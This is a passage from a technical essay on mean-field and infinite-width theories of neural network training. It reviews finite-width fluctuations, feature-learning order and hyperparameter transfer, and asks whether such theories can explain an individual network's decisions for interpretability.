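The two equations imply that $\delta$ grows in proportion to $\alpha^{k-1}$. A neuron's deviation therefore grows very little while the neuron barely moves, even if that period is long. With $k=4$, the deviation grows about a thousandfold as the alignment grows from 0.1 to 1. This takes about 50 units of time, over which a bound that applied the fastest rate throughout would allow growth by a factor of more than $10^{64}$.

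Deviations can also spread through the error that all the neurons share. One neuron's deviation might grow and perturb a second neuron that has not yet started to align. The second neuron's deviation could then grow and perturb a third, and a long enough chain would bring back exponential growth. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average effect of one neuron's deviation on the others is at most of order $1/T$. They prove that this assumption holds for targets with a single relevant direction, because the neurons that have not yet aligned with it point in many directions and align at different times.

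For such targets, they prove that the finite network stays close to the infinite one until it has learned the target to any fixed accuracy, even though this takes a time proportional to $d^{(k-2)/2}$. The conditions are strict. The inputs are Gaussian, each neuron's incoming weights keep a fixed length, and the activation function is the same as the function that generates the target. That function is even and has no part of degree below four and no negative coefficients.

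The theorem also requires at least $d^{13k}$ neurons and $d^{11k}$ training examples. Both numbers are polynomial in $d$, so exponential growth is avoidable. But with only 32 inputs and $k=4$, the required width is about $10^{78}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing at practical widths.

A more general version covers targets made from several "teacher" neurons, if their arrangement is sufficiently symmetric and they attract any neuron that comes close, but not targets that require a continuous spread of neurons. Glasgow and colleagues also warn that the limit could fail if a fixed fraction of the neurons drifted exponentially close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't at a minimum. Tiny differences between neurons would then determine where they went next, and a polynomial number of neurons might not be enough.

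Their simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. They used 32 inputs and compared networks of various widths, from 4,096 neurons up, with a much wider network that included the same initial neurons. The squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as $1/N$, and in every task it also shrank almost steadily during training. The deviations of individual neurons grew roughly in proportion to training time, not exponentially.

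Several of the tasks broke the theorem's assumptions, including one in which the answer was the product of four of the 32 inputs. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a task on which the approximation would fail and found none. However, they didn't vary the number of inputs enough to test how the error depends on it. They also used a wide finite network in place of the infinite one, so the comparison could not reveal any effect of neurons too rare to appear even in the wide network.

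The features in these experiments are slow to learn because the initial alignments are small, not because the features are rarely active. The results therefore support using mean-field theory over long training times, but they don't test it on a feature that matters for only 1 input in 10,000.

### Which features does a network learn first?

Two recent theories rank features by how strongly they affect the target. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher and a student network, each with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. The number of examples grows as $d^2$. The student knows the teacher's architecture and weight distribution and makes the best possible use of the data, so no other method can beat it on average with the same examples.

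The size of a teacher neuron's outgoing weight determines how much its feature affects the answers. With few examples, the student learns only nonlinear combinations of the teacher's features. As the number of examples grows, its neurons specialize, beginning with the features that have the largest outgoing weights. If all the outgoing weights are equal, nearly all the student neurons specialize together. If the weights vary continuously, the student goes through an unending series of transitions, and each weaker feature requires more data.

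This theory can distinguish strong features from weak ones because it tracks the student's alignment as a function of the outgoing weight, not as a single average. But Barbier and colleagues' formula also contains an integral over large matrices, which they take as a sign that equations for one typical neuron can't describe the problem on their own. The objection that mean-field methods ignore relations between neurons therefore has some merit in this regime, where width and data grow together.

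A practical algorithm may fail to find the features even when there is enough data. Barbier and colleagues tested several algorithms on targets where specialization should have been possible. One got stuck in a worse solution. Others failed or needed a training time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. For some distributions of outgoing weights, the evidence that the features are hard to find is inconclusive.

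Ren and colleagues derive the order in which stochastic gradient descent learns features when each step uses a new example. Their teacher has many orthogonal features with strengths $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots$. The student's output is a sum over neurons without the factor $1/N$, and its neurons start out extremely small. The theory follows these neurons individually, so it isn't a mean-field limit, but it shows what such a limit would have to reproduce.

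If the lowest degree in the activation function is $k$, the time to learn feature $p$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a_p\,\alpha_p^{\,k-2}}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the initial alignment of the neuron that eventually learns it. Doubling a feature's strength halves the time. A lucky initial alignment also helps, so a somewhat weaker feature can come before a stronger one. As in the example with one neuron, each feature appears abruptly after a long wait.

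For $k=4$, one can predict from the initial weights which neuron learns which feature. For each pair of a neuron and a feature, one multiplies the feature's strength by the neuron's squared alignment with it. The neuron in the pair with the largest product learns its feature first. That feature then no longer contributes to the error, so one removes the pair and finds the largest remaining product. Strong features therefore do not permanently block weak ones. Ren and colleagues prove that the neurons interfere with one another too little to change this order, provided there are far fewer features than inputs.

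Each feature this network learns ends up with a single neuron, the fewest possible. To learn the strongest $P$ features, the student needs on the order of $P\log P$ neurons. Ignoring constants, 1,000 neurons are enough for about 190 features, and 10,000 for about 1,400. The neurons without a feature stay close to zero. A network that is too narrow thus misses mainly the weakest features, whereas in the earlier calculation with equally common features, the missed features were random.

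The loss gives little indication of what is missing. Suppose that the strengths follow a power law, $a_p\propto p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than one half. Apart from logarithmic factors, Ren and colleagues find that the loss then falls as

$$L(t)\sim N^{1-2\beta}+t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}$$

where the dependence on the number of inputs is left out. The first term comes from features that the network is too narrow to learn, and it vanishes at infinite width. The second comes from features that it has not yet had time to learn.

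With $\beta=0.8$, the hundredth feature takes about 40 times as long to learn as the first. In an endless series of features, those after the thousandth would together account for only about 1 percent of the initial loss. The network learns each feature suddenly, but the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. In simulations with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 features, the best loss achievable with a given amount of computing fell only slightly faster than predicted.

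Both theories assume Gaussian inputs, on which all features are active equally often, so a feature can be weak but not rare. A rare feature may take much longer to learn than its share of the loss suggests. A feature that is always active with a strength of 0.01 accounts for 0.0001 of the squared error, the same as the feature that matters on 1 input in 10,000. But with activations of about 1, the always active feature contributes 0.01 to the gradient on a neuron's outgoing weight, 100 times as much as the rare one.

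## How closely do networks of practical width follow the limit?

Even a network with neurons for every feature differs from the infinitely wide one, because its neurons are a finite random sample. Its kernels and outputs vary between random initializations by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, and their averages over initializations differ from the infinite-width values by order $1/N$.

### Fluctuation and shift

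The earlier worked example, with linear neurons and a single input number, shows both effects. Suppose first that training is so lazy that the kernel stays fixed. The kernel is then the average of $a^2$ plus the average of $w^2$. This sum is 2 at infinite width, and in a network of $N$ neurons it typically differs from 2 by $2/\sqrt N$, which is 0.2 for 100 neurons.

If the network's output starts at 0 and its target is 1, its error at time $t$ is $e^{-Kt}$. The infinite network has $K=2$, so its error at $t=0.5$ is 0.368. A network with $K=1.8$ has an error of 0.407, and one with $K=2.2$ has an error of 0.333, so individual networks are off by about 10 percent. These two errors average 0.370, slightly above 0.368, because the error rises more when $K$ is 0.2 too low than it falls when $K$ is 0.2 too high. This excess is the systematic shift. Making the network four times as wide halves the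 fluctuation and divides the shift by four.

Ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks with different random starts, reduces the fluctuation but not the shift. An ensemble of 100 networks of width 100 fluctuates about as little as one network of width 10,000, but it has the same shift as a single network of width 100.

The fluctuation's effect on the loss is called the variance, and the shift's effect is called the bias. The fluctuation adds its square, which is of order $1/N$, to the squared error. While the network still has an error to correct, the shift also changes the loss by an amount of order $1/N$. So the shift can affect the loss as much as the fluctuation does, even though it changes the output much less.

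### How feature learning changes the fluctuations

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field*, extended their dynamical mean-field theory to finite widths. The theory weights each candidate set of kernels by $e^{NS}$, where $N$ is the width. $S$ is approximately quadratic around its peak at the infinite-width solution, so the kernels are approximately Gaussian with variance proportional to $1/N$. The peak is slightly asymmetric, which shifts the average kernels by an amount of order $1/N$.

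The theory calculates the size of the fluctuations from how much each order parameter would fluctuate if the others stayed fixed, and how a disturbance in one affects the rest. For example, a kernel that is too large in one layer changes the kernel of the next layer, which changes the errors, and the errors change all the kernels later in training.

In the linear example, we can follow this by hand. Let $U$ and $V$ be the averages of $u^2$ and $v^2$ over the neurons, where $u$ and $v$ are the sum and difference coordinates used before. The kernel is $U+V$. Training multiplies $U$ by some factor and divides $V$ by the same factor, so the product $UV$ never changes. Once the network has learned the task, $U-V=2\gamma_0$, where $\gamma_0$ is the strength of feature learning. Since $(U+V)^2=(U-V)^2+4UV$, the final kernel is

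$$K_{\text{final}}=2\sqrt{\gamma_0^2+UV}$$

Only $UV$ depends on the random start. It is about 1, give or take $2/\sqrt N$. For 100 neurons this gives:

| Strength $\gamma_0$ | Final kernel | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (kernel limit) | 2 ± 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.83 ± 0.14 | 5% |
| 10 | 20.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1% |

The more the network has to change to fit the task, the less its final kernel depends on where it started.

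Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. They trained 1,000 networks, each with one hidden layer of 256 tanh neurons, on a single example, and the spread of the results matched their theory quite accurately. The variance of the error on the training example rose, then fell to zero as the networks fitted it. With stronger feature learning, this peak was earlier and lower. The variance of the prediction on an unseen input settled above zero, but at a lower level when feature learning was stronger.

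The results are mixed in deeper networks. In a linear network of depth four, stronger feature learning could produce a larger peak in the variance of the error, and the variance of the kernels built up from layer to layer. However, the kernels grew faster than their fluctuations, so their relative fluctuations shrank.

More data makes finite-width effects worse. In a network with one hidden layer of linear neurons, the variance in the total training error is of order $P/N$ for $P$ examples, so the expansion in powers of $1/N$ breaks down when $P$ approaches $N$. Most real training sets are far beyond that point. The full theory also needs even more computing resources than the original one, because the number of entries it needs grows as $P^4T^4$ for $T$ time steps, reaching about a trillion for ten examples and 100 steps.

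Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, in ensembles of eight at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly, and ensembling did not remove the difference. For wide networks, the speed of learning differed from its extrapolated infinite-width value by an amount proportional to $1/N$, but this rule failed below about 100 channels. The ensembles' loss curves coincided after time was rescaled to correct for the different speeds, so the systematic shift in this experiment was mostly a delay.

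### Images and text

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths under µP, mostly on data that did not repeat, and asked at what width the results stopped changing.

The width needed to follow the limit closely depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of 5 million small images, residual networks with 128 channels stayed close to the widest ones for one full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, networks needed a width of about 512 for four passes with heavily altered copies of the images. Small transformers that filled in missing words in Wikitext-103, a collection of text, needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass. All these widths were within the range engineers used at the time, since GPT-3 had a width of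 12,288.

Because networks with equal losses can still differ, Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs on individual test inputs, their kernels and, in the transformers, the attention matrices that determine which earlier or later words each position draws on. As width increased, all of these approached the values of the widest network. They also plotted histograms of the preactivations that a single input produces across the neurons of a layer. In the residual networks, training changed the histograms from a bell curve to a different shape, which was nearly the same at every large width. This is fairly direct evidence for the mean-field prediction that the neurons of a wide layer follow a common distribution.

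How closely networks follow the limit depends on the scaling. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, networks scaled for the kernel limit behaved differently as they became wider, because wider ones learned features more slowly. The corresponding µP networks approached their limit at much smaller widths.

On the harder tasks, agreement also got worse during training. Networks of different widths followed the same loss curve at first, and then the narrower ones fell behind, one after another. Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fitted the formula

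$$L(N)=L_\infty+C\,N^{-\beta}$$

very well, but with exponents $\beta$ that differed between the tasks and were far from 1. The theory of small corrections predicts an exponent of 1 for every task, so it does not describe this stage. The good fit does suggest that the losses converge to some limit.

Ensembling helped little on these tasks. A single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones, and the narrow networks' bias was much larger than their variance. To explain this, Vyas and colleagues decomposed the kernel into directions that the network learns at different speeds. In a lazy network, the speeds were almost the same at every width, but a narrower network had more of the target in the slow directions. This matters most late in training, when only the slow directions remain to be learned. If they contain 2 percent of the target instead of 1 percent, the remaining loss is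 twice as large. The final kernels of the networks trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar difference.

The pattern can fail when networks train on repeated data. On a set of 200,000 images that the networks saw many times, the training losses did not converge at any width the researchers could try, although the test losses did. On a smaller set with half the images mislabeled, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

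### Outlying singular values

Networks can also be compared by their weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches activation vectors in different directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. For a large $N \times N$ matrix of independent random numbers of typical size $1/\sqrt N$, the singular values form a smooth bulk between 0 and 2, whose shape does not depend on the draw.

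Training adds learned directions to this random matrix. The simplest case is a single direction of strength $\theta$ that is independent of the random part. It produces a singular value outside the bulk only if $\theta$ exceeds 1, and that value is $\theta+1/\theta$. For example, a direction of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5.

Real training is more complicated because the learned directions depend on the initial random weights, through the same echoes that DMFT has to track. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) uses DMFT first to find the learned directions and then to find the singular values of the matrix that contains them. Its predictions agreed with simulations of a network with three hidden layers and ten input numbers.

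Lauditi and colleagues then examined residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 under µP. In the layer they plotted, the bulk of the singular values stayed in place through thousands of training steps, while a few outliers separated from it and grew. The outliers moved similarly in networks with 256 and 2,048 channels. They call this surprising because the theory assumes networks far wider than 256 channels.

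The picture fails on larger tasks. In a residual network with 256 channels trained on ImageNet, the bulk moved toward smaller values and grew a tail beyond its original edge. The same happened more strongly in GPT-style language models with widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. Lauditi and colleagues suspect that the number of outputs is responsible, because each output contributes its own learned direction at every step. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and so few such directions, while a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 has more than enough to fill the entire matrix.

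To test this explanation, they analyzed a linear network whose number of outputs grows with its width. A single step of gradient descent changed the whole bulk of its singular value spectrum, but the largest singular value still stabilized as the network became wider. A change in the bulk therefore does not by itself mean that networks of different widths behave differently. The calculation covers only one step, so it does not show how closely the spectra of fully trained language models approach a limit.

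### Why the best learning rate hardly moves

Under µP, a learning rate tuned on a small model often works well for a large one, which is puzzling if large models still reach a clearly lower loss. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) show in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* that the existence of a limit does not explain why the learning rate transfers.

Let $b_N$ be the distance between the best learning rates at width $N$ and at infinite width. Near its minimum, the loss is quadratic in the learning rate, so using the narrow network's rate in the infinite one raises the loss by an amount proportional to $b_N^2$. Tuning on a small model saves computing only if this increase shrinks faster than the gap in loss between the two networks. For instance, if both the gap and $b_N$ fall as $1/N$, the increase falls as $1/N^2$ and the learning rate transfers well, but if $b_N$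 falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, the increase falls as $1/N$, no faster than the gap.

Hyperparameter transfer across widths is fast in some problems but not in others. Ghosh and colleagues proved that it is fast for the weight penalty in a model with fixed random features. But when a ReLU network with 64 inputs had to classify whether a point lay inside a ball, the best learning rate converged too slowly for transfer to be useful, even under µP.

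For practical networks, they propose that training has a part that is stable across widths and a remainder that is not. To separate the two, they first smooth the path of the weights, so that the drop in loss at each step is close to the product of the gradient and the weight change. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$ and change $\delta W$, the contribution to the change in loss is

$$\sum_{i}\lambda_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ \text{the eigenvalues of}\ \tfrac12\big(G^\top\delta W+\delta W^\top G\big)$$

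Each eigenvalue gives the change in loss from one direction. The stable part is the sum, over all layers and steps, of the $k$ eigenvalues of largest magnitude, and the remainder is the sum of the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues applied this to small four-layer transformers, trained on Wikitext-103 with Adam at widths from 128 to 2,048. With $k=60$, the stable part was almost the same at every width and accounted for most of the drop in loss. The remainder accounted for less of the drop but for most of the benefit of extra width, especially late in training. It also depended only weakly on the learning rate, so the stable part largely determined which learning rate was best. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was nearly optimal at 2,048, although the gap between the loss and its limit shrank only as about $N^{-0.52}$.

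With Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over many directions, the division was less clear. Only about ten directions were stable across widths, and the learning rate from width 128 worked noticeably worse for wide models. Muon still reached lower losses overall. Stability across widths therefore depends partly on the optimizer. The evidence for the hypothesis remains qualitative.

In a smaller experiment, Ghosh and colleagues connected the remainder to particular inputs. They trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated how far down the ranked list of directions each image was learned. In a network of width 128, the average position was about 13. The images with the lowest positions were simple pictures of airplanes, learned almost entirely through the first direction. Those with the highest positions were more complex and had not been learned well. The best learning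 rate was the same at every width on the easiest quarter of the images, but it shifted clearly with width on the hardest 5 percent.

Averages over all inputs can hide disagreements on a minority of them. A hard image doesn't necessarily need a rarely active feature, but such features may well be part of the remainder. Ghosh and colleagues did not run this analysis on language models.

### Individual features remain untested

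All four papers found some form of agreement across widths, but they measured different things.

| Study | Quantities compared across widths | Where agreement or the theory was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | loss, outputs, kernels | narrow networks and large data sets |
| Vyas and colleagues | loss, outputs on single inputs, kernels, attention matrices, histograms of preactivations | ImageNet and text late in training, repeated data |
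| Lauditi and colleagues | singular values of weight matrices | ImageNet and language models, where the whole bulk changes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | loss, its stable part and remainder, best learning rate | Muon, hard images |

None of these quantities identifies a feature. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its features but leaves its kernel unchanged, as in the earlier cat and dog example. The rotation also leaves the singular values of the weight matrices unchanged.

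The histograms come closest, but each one shows the neurons' responses to a single input. Suppose half the neurons in a layer respond to a picture of a cat and half to a picture of a dog. Each histogram is the same whether the same neurons respond to both pictures or different neurons respond to each, but the layer has an animal feature in the first case and separate cat and dog features in the second. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the neurons' joint responses to many inputs.

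Rare features could also differ between networks that agree closely by every measure in the table. In a network with 4,096 neurons, a feature that each neuron acquires with probability one half appears in 2,048 of them, give or take 1.6 percent. If the probability is one in 1,000, about four neurons carry the feature, give or take two, which is a relative fluctuation of about 50 percent. Both fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, but the second would fall to 1.6 percent only in a network about 1,000 times as wide. The output comparisons would probably also miss a feature that is rarely active, since Vyas and colleagues averaged over only 100 test points for Wikitext-103.

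Nobody can train an infinitely wide network on these tasks, so the researchers used their widest network as a substitute. This is reasonable if the results change smoothly with width, but they may not. In one synthetic task that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and comparisons among narrower networks would not have revealed the shift.

There is even less evidence for large language models. The transformers in these experiments were small, and the limit they were meant to approximate keeps training time fixed as width grows. Vyas and colleagues warn that their results do not cover limits in which both grow together, as they do when developers train larger models on more data. They suggest that infinite-width theory may help explain induction heads, which are attention circuits that continue repeated text patterns, but they did not test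 this. None of the four papers checks whether language models of different widths learn the same individual features or circuits, or whether the same fraction of neurons carries them.

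## Can a theory of the distribution explain one network's decision?

Even if networks of every width learned the same features in the same proportions, we would still not know which features led a particular network to a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions directly. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of learning, which they call "learning mechanics", and think it and interpretability need each other. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

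Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. To illustrate, they ask the reader to try writing a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values. But theory could give interpretability a firmer basis. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when training and data make these assumptions true.

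They also want theory to explain how circuits form, a role they compare to that of evolution in biology. The comparison suggests a limit, because evolution explains why dogs have kidneys, but a vet still has to examine a particular dog to find out why it is ill.

### Every interpretation is an idealization

The two proponents of mean-field methods who discussed modular addition on a research forum see a closer connection. They argue that every interpretation relies on an idealization. When researchers say they understand a mechanism, they mean that they understand a simplified model and that the real network behaves enough like it. For example, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, approximate a network's activations by sums of a few directions from a long list. This idealization comes from compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics. A network of infinite width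 is also an idealization, and the proponents want to add mean-field models to the idealizations that interpretability researchers can use.

This is a good answer to the complaint that no real network is infinitely wide. The rotation account of modular addition is idealized too, since trained neurons don't follow perfect waves. But interpretability researchers test their idealizations on the network they are explaining, as OpenAI's researchers did when they froze everything outside a circuit and checked that the model still performed its task. Mean-field theorists usually compare their models with a population of neurons or an average over networks. A mean-field model explains a particular network only after someone has matched the model's types of neuron to actual neurons in the network and tested the match by changing those neurons.

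*generalization and infinite width*, a later post by one of the two proponents, describes what would be matched. Each neuron has a "job", and the weight between two neurons in neighboring layers is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on their jobs, much as it did for the S, D and C neurons that closed quoted strings. In a network that computes a logical circuit, the jobs in a layer can correspond to the circuit's gates. Neurons are independent only given their jobs and how those jobs interact, so the theory can describe neurons that work together. An interpreter then has to understand the list of jobs, which can be long but doesn't grow with the network's width.

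The proponents' own analogy shows what this leaves out. A bakery depends on the economy, but one bakery's closing barely affects the economy. Because the economy determines roughly how many bakeries a neighborhood has, an economist could predict that number correctly without knowing that a particular bakery closed because its lead baker retired.

Simon and colleagues report that many theorists similarly regard practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that networks could not get in any other way. Even if the hypothesis is true, a network's odd answer to one input may come from the noise, which the infinite model omits.

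### A skeptic's partial change of mind

*Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 forum post about Simon and colleagues' paper, objects that learning mechanics promises too little. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained facts that experiments had already revealed. Its main practical success is a set of rules, such as µP, for adjusting settings as models grow, and the reviewer argues that engineers could have found these by trial and error or with a simple toy model. The reviewer also talked to engineers and concluded that the theory had not been useful for language models. On interpretability, the reviewer sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one.

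This pessimism began earlier. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, by the same writer, describes the field in 2016, when theorists were trying to prove limits on how much worse a network could do on new data than on its training data. That year, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks easily fit random labels, from which there is nothing to generalize. The same architecture and training method can therefore produce a network that generalizes or one that doesn't, so a theory has to take the data into account.

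Within days, the reviewer had become more positive about mean-field theory in particular. The reviewer had associated infinite width with the kernel limit and had credited µP to the genius of one person, Greg Yang. Further reading and conversations changed both impressions. Networks scaled by $1/N$ do learn features, and Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through networks with random weights. The field now looked to the reviewer like a research tradition that had progressed cumulatively and made predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer planned to recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers.

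The reviewer still considered it far from established that theory would explain why trained networks generalize, why certain architectures work, or which features a network learns. A commenter objected that µP only keeps activations at a stable size and seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. The reviewer largely agreed, but said that µP mattered as evidence that theory can produce something useful. The reviewer's change of mind was therefore about whether the field makes progress, and it doesn't answer the earlier objection about understanding or auditing a particular network.

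### More features than neurons

One reader of the proponents' post asked about networks with no neurons to spare. The experiment in which 2,048 separately trained neurons reproduced a clover leaf seemed to need many extra neurons to fill out the whole distribution. But real networks may store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Work on superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and the reviewer argues that its toy models have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, since at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them.

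In superposition, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. The layer can therefore hold 10,000 features if only a few are active at a time. If ten features are active with a strength of 1, their overlaps add an error of about $0.03\times\sqrt{10}$, or 0.1, to the reading of any other feature. With 40 active features, the error is about 0.2, and a detection threshold of 0.5 would produce about 60 false detections among the 10,000 features.

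The usual mean-field limit removes this shortage. If the number of features stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, the overlaps vanish and each feature can have many neurons to itself. A theory of superposition has to let the number of features grow with the width, as Barbier and colleagues did for their teacher and student networks.

The proponent who answered the reader said that the neurons don't have to fill the whole distribution. The distribution may have thousands of dimensions, but the output on a given input is a single number, to which every neuron adds a little. If the neurons are independent draws from a suitable distribution and their activations are bounded, then $N$ of them give an output that is accurate to within about

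$$\frac{\log N}{\sqrt N}$$

on almost all inputs. Ignoring constants, this is 0.13 for 4,096 neurons and 0.014 for a million. The hard part is proving that a suitable distribution exists. In the model of superposition that the proponent had studied, each component has its own theory, and an extra term represents the interference between them. When the width is small, the proponent conceded, this is no longer the usual mean-field setting, and the account is heuristic.

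*generalization and infinite width* adds that circuits in superposition may make one another behave more like mean-field circuits, because they share the network's total weight. If a penalty on large weights in effect limits the sum of the squared weights to 100, a single circuit could use all of it, but 100 circuits sharing it equally would get only 1 each, as if each faced a much stronger penalty. Each circuit might then learn features as in the mean-field limit, even in a network with the kernel scaling. The post presents this as a conjecture that is unlikely to lead to a complete theory of finite networks, partly because some circuits depend on a single neuron or a handful of them, too few to average over.

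The reply to the reader is convincing about how quickly averages converge, but it helps less with individual decisions. "Almost all inputs" allows exceptions, and people tend to ask for an explanation when a network has done something unusual. Interference between features is a likely cause of such behavior. In the example above, the theory can predict that the network will wrongly detect about 60 features, but which ones depends on how the directions overlap in that network.

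### How much can an explanation leave out?

Any explanation shorter than the full list of weights discards something. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose bounding the effect of what is discarded. They borrow renormalization from physics, where it means averaging out detail finer than a chosen resolution while tracking how this affects large-scale behavior.

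An investigator would choose an acceptable error and a quantity to explain, such as the probability that a model refuses a request. The method would then return a reduced set of features, ranked by their influence on that quantity, and a limit on how much everything else could change it. Greenspan and colleagues say that current interpretability tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss.

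We can see what such a limit would do for a single decision by splitting a network's output into the part that the explanation covers, $g(x)$, and a remainder:

$$f(x)=g(x)+r(x),\qquad |r(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose the model refuses a request if $f(x)$ is above 0.5. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the discarded detail can't have changed the decision when $g(x)=0.8$, but it might have when $g(x)=0.55$.

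The remainder can be small on average and still be large on a rare input, so a close match between loss curves doesn't limit the remainder for an individual decision.

Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that the relevant features of real networks can be separated from negligible detail in this way. They expect to show this first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they consider a probabilistic bound more realistic than a strict one. They also suggest testing a bound experimentally by disturbing only the directions that are irrelevant according to the theory and measuring whether the chosen quantity moves by more than the permitted error. This test could refute a proposed bound, but it could not rule out a rare, damaging disturbance that nobody tried.

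A reader of *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post about using this kind of physics for interpretability, raised a more basic problem. The reader described trying to understand how a tiger behaves from chemical measurements of every tiny region of its body, given in scrambled order. The reader asked whether the physicists' methods could distinguish the tiger's different cells and tissues or only describe its overall thermodynamics, and whether those methods assumed that trained networks stay about as uniform as they were before training.

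The reply granted that physics has no such record with tigers, but pointed to its success with impure metals, where a physicist can treat the few impurities nearest the point of interest individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. An explanation of a network's behavior might similarly consist of a few specific circuits and a statistical theory of everything else. This seems to me the most promising role for a theory of the distribution, because the circuits would provide the specific explanation. But the reply doesn't explain how to find them.

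### Building a spam filter and explaining its mistake

Hayek distinguished between predicting a pattern and predicting an instance. For example, suppose a mean-field calculation predicts that when a network is trained to filter spam, one neuron in 100 will come to respond to forged sender addresses. If the neurons are independent, the network needs at least 459 neurons to keep the chance of having no such neuron below 1 percent.

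The company also needs a learning rate, which it can often tune on a narrower network if it uses µP. The pattern the theory predicts is enough for both choices, so the company doesn't need to know which neurons will respond to forged addresses.

Suppose the trained filter deletes every email that scores above 0.5, and one of them is a genuine invoice. If the theory predicts an average score of 0.9 for this invoice, with a spread of 0.1 between networks with different random starts, practically all of these networks would have deleted it. The cause must then lie in what they share, such as their training data, and the theory can help to find it. But if the predicted average is 0.55, with the same spread and a bell-shaped distribution, about 31 percent of the networks would have let the invoice through. The theory could predict this percentage exactly without explaining why this filter was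 among the other 69 percent.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* made a similar distinction between properties of materials. Many substances behave like a gas regardless of their details, but the details of a particular piece of metal can affect when it fractures.

The kernel equation offers one way to study a particular filter. If its output starts at zero, adding up all the changes during training gives

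$$f(x)=-\sum_\mu\int_0^T K_t(x,x_\mu)\,e_\mu(t)\,dt$$

where $K_t$ is the kernel at time $t$ and $e_\mu$ is the error on training email $\mu$. Each term is the contribution of one training email to the invoice's score. If most of the score comes from a group of spam emails with the same subject line, the company has learned something useful. With squared error and very small training steps, the equation holds at any width, provided that one uses the filter's own kernel. Simon and colleagues list methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace outputs to training data among the existing uses of theory.

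But to explain the filter's decision this way, one has to replace the theory's average kernel with measurements from the actual network. The contributions also don't show what would have happened without a given email, because removing it would have changed the errors on all the others. And they trace the score to training emails without showing how the filter computed it.

To explain the filter's decision about the invoice, an investigator has to look inside the filter. Suppose the invoice scored 0.55, and the score falls to 0.45 when the investigator replaces the activations of the neurons that respond to forged addresses with their averages. The theory could have predicted that the filter would have four or five of these neurons, but not that, in this filter, they would also respond to the invoice's address, which is unusual but genuine.
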